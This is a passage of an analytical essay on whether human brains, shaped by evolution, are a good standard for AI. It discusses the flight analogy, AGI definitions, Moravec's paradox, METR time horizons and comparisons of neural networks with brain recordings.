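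Kokotajlo's example is flight. In the 1890s a sceptic could have listed many things that birds did and machines did not, such as flapping, soaring for hours and steering through gusts, and nobody fully understood how birds did them. Kokotajlo guessed that the important factor was how much power an engine produced for its weight. An assistant then collected data on historical engines, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscles on this measure. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but that the decade of its invention depended on engines. He suggests that the important quantities in AI might similarly be the size of a network and how long it trains.

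His case is stronger because he made the guess before he saw the data. But flight is a single example, and everyone already knew that it had succeeded. A study of self-copying machines would have made evolution look much harder to match. He calls the comparison weak evidence and would like to see a survey of other cases in which people tried to build something that already existed in nature.

His positive forecast has held up fairly well since 2021. Leading training runs have used more computation than Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, and the resulting systems are far more capable than those of 2021. They are not yet transformative in Cotra's sense, so the comparison with the aeroplane is incomplete.

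Kokotajlo also says that a better sceptical argument would have to show that AI needs some feature of the brain, and that people will not find out how to supply it soon after they have the size and training time. He sketches one about learning from few examples. Running a company or designing new chips gives a learner little data, and a slow learner would make many expensive mistakes before its skills were useful. If larger networks remained slow learners and decades of research had not helped, there would be good reason to expect a long wait. He was not convinced, partly because someone in 1895 could have made equally plausible arguments about energy efficiency and control in flight, and both would have been wrong. Still, it is the right kind of argument, and *Why Brains Beat AI* does not make one, because it only suggests that the missing features may be necessary.

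### Whether the best designs would be unlike brains

Kelly draws a different lesson from aircraft. No animal flies with propellers on a fixed wing, and he expects artificial minds to be just as unlike natural ones. He also argues that only something very like living brain tissue could think in a very human way at a practical speed.

The history of flight also supports the opposite view. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, an essay that argues for comparing AI with brains, points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds. They developed simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels, and built a machine with wings. An aeroplane has no feathers and does not flap, but it resembles a bird far more than an airship does. Like a bird, an aeroplane stays up because air flows over its wings, whereas an airship floats.

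So the example of flight cannot show whether the best designs for thinking are unlike brains until someone says in what respect they might differ. Mismatch gives some reason to expect a different pattern of abilities, since a machine built for programming does not need to be good at throwing or recognising faces. It gives much less reason to expect a different way of learning, because the way brains learn may already suit unfamiliar problems. We also cannot infer from mismatch how close the best design under biological limits is to the best design without them.

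### Are humans near the minimum for civilisation?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom says that we are probably best thought of as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). He says we filled this role because we got there first, not because we are well adapted to it.

The part about adaptation is a mismatch argument, but the claim that humans are near the minimum depends on timing. Suppose that our ancestors' intelligence rose slowly, over millions of years, and that a technological civilisation appears soon, by evolutionary standards, after a species becomes clever enough to start one. The first species to cross that threshold would then build its civilisation before it had time to evolve much further, so its members would be only just above the minimum.

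The history of farming suggests that civilisation did not begin as soon as people were capable of it. People lived in the Fertile Crescent for tens of thousands of years before farming began there. Then, within several thousand years of the end of the last Ice Age, groups in the Middle East, Mexico and other places began to farm independently. The Americas had little or no contact with the Middle East by then, and it is unlikely that separate populations all became clever enough at about the same time. A more stable climate with reliable growing seasons is a better explanation.

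A defender of Bostrom's claim can answer that this delay is short by evolutionary standards. The last glacial period began about 115,000 years ago, while humans took millions of years to evolve from apes, so people may have had little time to move beyond the threshold. Nobody seems to have farmed in the warm period before the ice returned either, perhaps because people then were not quite clever enough. But Neubauer's team found that brain size was already within the present range 300,000 years ago, and the absence of farming has other possible explanations, such as small and scattered populations.

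The most serious rival explanation is culture. The economist Brad DeLong's *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful* quotes a passage arguing that humans are not so impressive when they compete with other apes at solving problems alone. Their advantage is that they learn from each other, so knowledge accumulates over generations. If civilisation required enough accumulated knowledge and enough people to share it, then when it began is poor evidence of how clever any one person had to be. But the ability to learn from others also had to evolve, so there might still have been a threshold for social learning, rather than for individual reasoning, and humans might still be just above it.

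The claim is therefore plausible but far from established. Even if true, it does not show how much better a mind could be. Someone who can only just reach a high shelf is near the minimum height for reaching it, but might still be taller than nearly everyone else. To show that there is a lot of room above the human level, we would need other evidence, such as the slowness of neurons or the performance of actual machines.

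## Human ability as a standard for AI

Most definitions of AGI use human ability as the target, and the best-known measure of AI progress rates tasks by how long people take to do them. If people are poorly suited to mathematics and programming, both the target and the measure could be misleading.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to calling human intelligence "general". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk from February 2025 in which he said that it is "actually quite specialized". On a podcast in December 2025, he said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that they are under the illusion that their own minds are general. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because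 they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure a real computer can. Hassabis also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and jumbo jets, using brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering".

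The comparison with Turing machines is true in one sense but shows little about intelligence. Someone with unlimited paper and patience could run a chess program by hand. If the program examines ten million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, one second of the program's work would take the person about 19 years. A cheap laptop with enough memory could also run any program, so this ability doesn't distinguish a clever system from a stupid one. Hassabis's claim about learning is stronger, because a learner has to find the procedure instead of being given it, but nobody has shown that brains could learn everything computable.

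In much of the dispute, LeCun and Hassabis are discussing different questions. LeCun's chess example concerns how well people can do a task, while Hassabis's examples concern how many tasks they can do. People could have an unusually wide range of abilities and still be far from the best possible level at most of them. Step 4 of the mismatch argument concerns how well people do tasks, so it is compatible with everything Hassabis said, including his remark about hunter-gatherers.

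### The case for dropping "general"

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues set out the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that people who call humans general can mean either that an educated adult can do many kinds of task or that humanity can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both meanings are circular, because they define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the model of it.

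Goldfeder and colleagues base their positive argument on evolution. Natural selection made people good at the skills they needed to survive in the physical world. Those skills feel easy because they were critical to survival, even when they are computationally hard. People can adapt very well within the range of tasks they evolved for, but they cannot reach a high level outside it. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' work on evolutionary mismatch, and suggest that AI will be most valuable where human judgement is systematically poor, as in statistics with many variables.

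Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is their test case. Ordinary computers can run programs that play far better than he does, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. The rating system that chess players use gives an idea of the gap. It predicts that a player rated *d* points below an opponent will score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

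points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half. Rating lists put the best programs roughly 800 points above Carlsen, although the comparison is loose because people and programs rarely play each other. With *d* = 800, he would score about one point in a hundred games. Energy doesn't explain the difference either, since a program on a phone uses less power than a brain and can still beat any grandmaster.

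Chess is therefore a clear case in which the human brain is not the best design, even within tight limits on size and power. It is weaker evidence that people cannot adapt beyond ancestral tasks, since Carlsen learned chess and the students in Liu and Bedny's study learned to program in a semester. Such people cannot reach the level of a machine, however, and Goldfeder and colleagues' claim is plausible only if "a high level" means something like machine level.

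They reply to Hassabis that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so even a brain that is approximately a Turing machine can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 40 yes-or-no inputs has to cover 2⁴⁰ cases, so writing down a typical one takes about a trillion bits. At ten bits per second, a person would need about 3,500 years to memorise it.

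But the same is true of machines. A laptop could store that rule, but a typical rule with 100 inputs takes about 10³⁰ bits to store, far more than all the computers in the world can hold. Every physical system can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible rules, so the fact that people can't handle most of them isn't evidence that people are more specialised than anything else.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

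Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for good solutions by testing one possibility after another. Let *f* be the function that gives each possibility its value, and let *d* be the list of values an algorithm has found after *m* tests. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂ that never test the same possibility twice,

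Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

where each sum runs over every possible function *f*. Averaged over all possible problems, then, no search algorithm is better than any other. Similar results hold for algorithms that learn from examples.

For example, if each of three boxes is either empty or contains a coin, there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens boxes 1 and 2, and another opens boxes 1 and 3. Each finds at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements, so neither method is better. If boxes 1 and 2 always match, only four arrangements remain. The first searcher succeeds in two of them and the second in three. The second method is now better because it doesn't open a box whose contents are already known from box 1.

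Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system can meet a definition of AGI that covers every computable task. Their conclusion is fair if the definition requires one system to do better than all others at every task. But the theorem gives every function equal weight, and nearly all functions are patternless, like the typical rule with 40 inputs. Real tasks are all subject to the same physics, and many involve the same objects, languages and people. One learner can therefore be better than another across all the tasks people have reason to care about, just as the second searcher was better once the boxes matched.

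Like Kelly, Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists do better when resources are limited, because a system that divides its energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This argument is separate from the theorem and assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can hurt when they compete for space in the network. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

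Specialised systems do well at some tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues' best example is AlphaFold, which was built to predict the shapes of proteins. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that one general-purpose model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and that it also leads in software engineering, science and computer use. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that large models often send different inputs to different parts of the network, and so are specialised internally. That may be true, but if a broad system counts as specialised whenever it succeeds, no broad system could count against their view.

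They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. The proposal avoids treating human performance as a ceiling.

The proposal still uses human ability as a standard, because its definition includes "any task humans can do". Overall learning speed is also hard to measure, since a system might learn chess quickly and cookery slowly. Anyone measuring it has to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts. Goldfeder and colleagues say that tasks outside the human range should have "utility", but they leave open what that means.

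### Definitions of AGI with and without humans

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Like LeCun, Hendrycks and colleagues start from evolution, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a definition should start from human abilities because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, with many distinct abilities "honed by evolution".

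Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with an educated adult on ten broad abilities, which they take from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many tests to many people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the score, so a system that matches the adult on all ten scores 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
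|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this family of definitions highly because it draws on a century of test development and has a precise reference group. It adds that researchers should disclose how they adapted the tests and chose the weights, because psychologists did not design the theory to judge machines.

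Evolutionary mismatch matters to this definition because its standard is a brain plus many years of school. Ancestral humans would have scored zero for reading and writing. The method of finding abilities also depends on differences between people, so an ability that nobody has cannot show up in the tests, however useful it would be. The score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics, so a later system that proves new theorems could score no higher. It would be useful to know that a machine had matched a particular evolved and educated mind, but a score of 100 could not show how far beyond that mind the machine had gone.

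Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. This choice is reasonable, but it makes the human standard easier for a machine to reach, because natural selection shaped those skills over a very long time.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that the levels separate depth (how well a system performs particular tasks) from breadth (how many tasks it can handle). For depth, a "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one does better than everyone.

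A percentile shows how a machine ranks among people but not how large the differences are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the median adult can remember 7 random digits after one hearing and the champion 100. Devices that remember 101 digits and a billion digits would both be superhuman. At a task that people evolved to do, such as keeping their balance on rough ground, even the median adult may be close to what a human body allows, so a machine that reaches "competent" could be nearly as good as the best person. The same level could therefore represent very different achievements, depending on how well people do the task.

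In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026), Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. This raises the standard from one educated adult, as in the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, to the best that anyone has done in each field. Evolutionary mismatch would still apply, because even the best human mathematician has a brain that did not evolve for mathematics.

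Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of 2007 makes no mention of people. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give it a formula:

ϒ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments *μ*, and *V* is the agent's expected reward in each. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count for far more than complex ones. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, while one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

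This weighting also means that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't make all agents equal, because simple environments have patterns to exploit. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible, arguing that no finite system could do well in so many environments, but a measure can be useful even if nothing gets a perfect score. The better objection is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter accepted that turning their measure into a test would require solving practical problems first.

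Under this definition, a human brain is one more agent with a score, so it has no special status that evolutionary mismatch could undermine. Mismatch would matter only in explaining why the brain did better in some environments than in others. The drawback is that the weights given to environments are unrelated to what people need, so a simple game that nobody would ever play counts for more than running a hospital.

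### Moravec's paradox as a prediction

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement were shaped by about a billion years of selection, whereas abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". In his view, people find abstract thought hard because they have not yet mastered it, not because it is especially difficult in itself.

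If Moravec is right, machines should overtake people first at the skills humans acquired most recently. To test this, we need evidence of each skill's age that doesn't depend on how easy the skill seems, just as we did for Davis's puzzle about novels. Vision and walking are clearly old because other animals have them, while reading, mathematics and programming are clearly new. Language falls in between, since it is far older than writing but no other species has anything quite like it.

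The scores for GPT-5 fit the prediction fairly well. It gets full marks only in mathematics and in reading and writing, the two abilities that depend most on recent inventions. It averages 5 out of 10 on vision and hearing, which are ancient. Hendrycks and colleagues took the list from tests of people, so they did not choose the abilities to fit the paradox. However, the models had learned mainly from text, which would also favour reading over vision, so the scores cannot show whether text or evolution explains the pattern.

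### Programming, mathematics and robotics in 2026

Results in programming now strongly support the prediction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Programming and mathematics do not advance at exactly the same pace, though. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on an index of mathematics tests but came behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of software engineering.

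The most striking results are in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The problem concerns two ways of getting a single number from a square table of numbers. To get the permanent, take one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply them, and add up the products for every way of doing this. The determinant is the same except that half of the products are subtracted. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, uses a table with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9:

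determinant = 1(45 − 48) − 2(36 − 42) + 3(32 − 35) = 0

permanent = 1(45 + 48) + 2(36 + 42) + 3(32 + 35) = 450

A table with 20 rows has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, such products. Shortcuts can compute the determinant in only thousands of steps. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that, for the permanent, the number of steps in the best known method that only adds and multiplies keeps doubling as the table grows. Valiant conjectured that no such method could be fast, and the proof shows he was right. The proof does not settle the more famous question of P versus NP, because ordinary computers can also manipulate the individual digits of a number.

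An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, by 张 (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later, with some of the same ideas but different key steps. It also quotes the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur as saying that the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques.

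People had worked on VP ≠ VNP for 47 years before AI systems proved it, so the proof is good evidence that machines can exceed the best human performance at a very recent skill. It also contradicts any claim that the brain sets an upper limit on research mathematics. But Moravec was thinking of programs that applied explicit rules to symbols, while the systems that found the proof learned from a vast amount of human writing. He was right that machines would become very good at abstract thought, but this was much harder to achieve than he expected.

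Robotics also seemed to fit the prediction at the start of 2026. LeCun pointed out in January that AI could pass the bar exam and write code, but there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere, in all conditions. Other old skills fit less well. Vision was once a standard example of the paradox, but machines abruptly got better at recognising objects in about 2012. Children everywhere learn to speak without lessons, yet by January LeCun was explaining the success of language models by saying that "language is easy".

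### Whether researchers' choices explain the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he sorts tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI. Measuring the brightness of a picture is easy for both, and predicting stock prices is hard for both. Researchers seldom discuss either kind of task, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones are hopeless. They talk about tasks that people can do and machines can't, which make good research problems, and tasks that machines do much better than people, which make good products. If we look only at those, tasks that are hard for people will seem easy for machines.

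Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each of the four kinds, so human difficulty reveals nothing about machine difficulty and the correlation is zero. Researchers discuss 50 of the tasks that are easy only for people, 50 that are easy only for machines, and 5 of each of the other kinds. Among the tasks they discuss, the correlation is

(5 × 5 − 50 × 50) / (55 × 55) ≈ −0.82

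which looks like a powerful law, although it comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

This is a serious problem for the popular version of the paradox, but less so for the evolutionary version, which predicts the order in which machines overtake people and does not depend on a correlation across all possible tasks. The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid Narayanan's objection because psychologists chose the abilities long before anyone applied them to AI, but ten abilities are a very small sample.

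Narayanan explains AI's strengths differently. AI does well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete and a program can check millions of attempts, and badly in open ones such as law, where nobody can quickly tell a good argument from a bad one. Epoch AI similarly finds that recent progress has sped up most in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted and where computers can check the answers.

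To compare this explanation with Moravec's, we need recent skills that are hard to check and ancient skills that are easy to check.

| | Cheap to check | Slow or costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient skill | Recognising objects: rapid progress from about 2012 | Housework: no domestic robots by January 2026 |
| Recent skill | Programming and proofs: at or above the level of skilled people | Designing tests for AI: weak, but improving |

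Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in work described in METR's November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human brains did not evolve to design AI evaluations, so on Moravec's account this should be one of the first things machines master. Models are getting better at it, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached a standard that METR calls borderline, but they are much further ahead at programming.

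In these four cases, how easily a computer can check the answer predicts machine performance better than the age of the skill does. Four cases are very few, and a defender of Moravec could choose others, but these four make evolutionary age a less credible basis for forecasting what AI will do next. They do not affect step 4 of the mismatch argument, because whether the brain is the best design for a task is a separate question from whether engineers will find that task easy.

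Narayanan also doubts that machines will reason at a superhuman level, since the same shortages of knowledge and feedback limit people and AI. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is a clear counterexample in mathematics, but its implications are less certain for law or medicine, where no equivalent of Lean can check an argument.

### How METR's time horizon works

METR instead uses human working time as a unit of measurement. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in a few minutes.

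METR first collects software tasks and either times skilled people doing them or estimates how long they would take. A note of March 2026 from METR describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar ones. Each model usually attempts each task eight times, and METR records whether it passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

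where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If, for example, *h* is 20 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of 5-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 80-hour tasks. The choice of success rate therefore matters a lot. The same model has a horizon of 20 hours at 50 per cent reliability and 5 hours at 80 per cent.

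METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best models then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

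The pace of progress has surprised even people who follow it closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. The true value could have been between 5 and 66 hours, partly because METR had few long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to do them.

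### How mismatch could distort the scale

Human time is a good measure of how hard a task is for people, but people may be slow for reasons that don't affect machines. Tracing a program through a thousand updates by hand, at five seconds each, would take a person about 83 minutes, much of it spent writing down values that don't fit in working memory. A computer would do it in a fraction of a second. On METR's scale, the trace would count as a longer task than writing a short function that takes an expert half an hour to think of.

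The horizon therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Imagine a model that succeeds at 90 per cent of 16-hour tasks that mostly involve keeping track of details, but at only 10 per cent of 16-hour tasks that mostly involve judgement. With equal numbers of each, it succeeds half the time, so its horizon is about 16 hours. If three quarters of the tasks are about details, its success rate is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

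and its horizon is longer, although the model has not changed. If human brains are worse suited to keeping track of details than to making judgements, a benchmark with many detailed tasks will make AI look more advanced than one with many judgements.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. In data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Evolutionary mismatch could explain this unevenness, but so could the particular tasks in that range.

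A constant error would do less harm. If people were always three times slower than a better-designed mind, every time horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found something similar when testing other errors in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10 per cent or more.

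Mismatch might not produce a constant error, however. Long programming projects have more parts to keep track of, so human time could grow faster than the amount of work. Suppose that human time is proportional to work raised to the power 1.2, an invented figure. When the horizon in human time doubles every 3.6 months, the amount of work a model can do doubles every

3.6 × 1.2 ≈ 4.3 months

so progress measured in work is slower than the graph suggests. The bias could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short, and that this could change the doubling time.

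AI models have shorter time horizons on ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are often vague and their results hard to check, so much of this difference probably has nothing to do with human evolution. But the difference confirms that one number in human hours cannot describe a model's ability at every kind of task.

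### Why human hours are still useful

A company deciding whether to use AI wants to know how much human work it could save, and for that purpose it doesn't matter why people are slow. If a task takes a programmer ten hours at $80 an hour, a machine that can do it saves up to $800, whether the programmer spent those hours thinking hard or looking up forgotten variable names. A scale based on an ideal programmer would be less useful here, because the company would be saving the time of its actual programmers.

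METR has also used human time to measure how much AI helps people. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Both groups had the same evolved human limits, so mismatch affects the comparison very little.

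Comparisons with employees can also correct impressions that come from benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer would learn more from this result than from knowing that the same kind of system can prove theorems no mathematician could.

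## Do the most capable AI systems resemble brains?

If the brain's way of processing information were the best available, AI systems should come to resemble brains as engineers improve them, even if no one intends it. Researchers have tested this mainly for internal representations, by comparing activity inside artificial neural networks with recordings from monkeys and people. The networks all run on ordinary computer chips, so their hardware doesn't resemble a brain. These comparisons require access to a network's internal activity, which companies seldom give for their best systems, so most of the evidence comes from networks that are smaller or older than today's leading ones.

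### How researchers measure similarity

Suppose a monkey looks at a few thousand photographs while an electrode records activity in its visual cortex, and a network that recognises objects processes the same photographs. Researchers take the activity of the units in one layer of the network, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, and look for a weighted sum that predicts the electrode's signal *y*:

predicted *y* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + ... + *b*

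They choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* using most of the photographs, with a penalty for large weights so that the formula doesn't fit the noise. They then predict the signal for the remaining photographs and calculate the correlation *r* between the predictions and the recordings. A high correlation means that the network contains much of the information in the brain signal, in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the network may produce it differently from the brain.

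Even a perfect model of the brain would not reach a correlation of 1, because neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and instruments add errors of their own. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best correlation anyone could achieve with a given set of recordings. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, estimate it for language by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's. The usual score is

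score = *r* / noise ceiling

For example, if the predictions have a correlation of 0.42 with the recordings and the ceiling is 0.70, the score is 0.60. Some researchers instead report the share of the variance a model explains, which is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 36 per cent of the variance, so scores from different studies are often not comparable.

### Vision: a plateau or a decline?

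Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 image-recognition networks of different sizes and designs, on datasets ranging from one picture per category to the full collection. They compared the networks with recordings from four areas of the monkey visual cortex. They also compared behaviour, by checking whether the networks confused the same objects with each other as primates do. Two formulas summarise the results:

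similarity to brain activity = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^(−0.16)

similarity in behaviour = 1 − 1.4 *C*^(−0.06)

Here *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ FLOP. The table gives the values these formulas produce.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Similarity to brain activity | Similarity in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10²⁵ (extrapolated) | 0.47 | 0.73 |

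As training grows, the networks' pattern of abilities, or at least their pattern of mistakes, keeps getting closer to that of primates, but their internal representations stop getting closer at a score of about 0.48. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the formulas may not hold far beyond the sizes they tested, so the last row is only a rough guide.

A network's similarity to the brain also depends on its training data. Training on handwritten digits hardly increased it, while training on varied photographs of objects increased it a lot. This supports the idea that networks come to resemble brains partly because they have to represent the same world.

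Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that networks can become less similar to brains as they become more accurate. They looked at how well networks predict activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition in monkeys. The best predictions improved until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the best predictions got worse.

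The same reversal appeared when a second set of monkey recordings was compared with hundreds of networks from a public library. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects about as well as people, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched the recordings only about as well as MobileNetV3 (2019).

A third test may explain why. Players of an online game marked the parts of a photograph that helped them to recognise the object, and Linsley and colleagues calculated which parts most affected each network's decision. The network closest to people explained about half of the variance in the players' choices. More accurate networks resembled people less, and often relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks. When the team trained networks to use the features people had marked, the networks also became better at predicting the activity of the monkeys' neurons.

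*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether similarity declines or only levels off. Similarity levelled off as training grew in all eight datasets, which included electrode recordings from monkeys and three kinds of brain measurement in people. Averaged across the datasets, more accurate networks still had slightly higher similarity scores. A plateau therefore seems more general than a decline. The decline that Linsley and colleagues found may be particular to the inferotemporal cortex, or to their method of following only the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy.

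The height of the plateau depends partly on the measurement. When Gokce and colleagues used more brain recordings to choose the weights in the prediction formula, scores rose steadily. Adding recordings helped more than anything else they tried, and for four of the eight datasets, the fitted curves approach a perfect score. With too few recordings, even a network exactly like the brain could get a mediocre score, so a score of one half does not mean that half of what the network does is unlike the brain.

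### Language models and the language network

For language, AlKhamissi and colleagues studied eight Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared 34 copies of each model, saved at different points during training, with five sets of recordings from the brain's language network, made while people read or listened to English. The training text contained about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

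The models' similarity to the brain barely changed during the first 128 million tokens of training. It then rose sharply, peaked at between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and stayed level or fell after that. The rise closely tracked the models' grasp of grammar. Their knowledge of the world and common-sense reasoning kept improving long after similarity to the brain had peaked.

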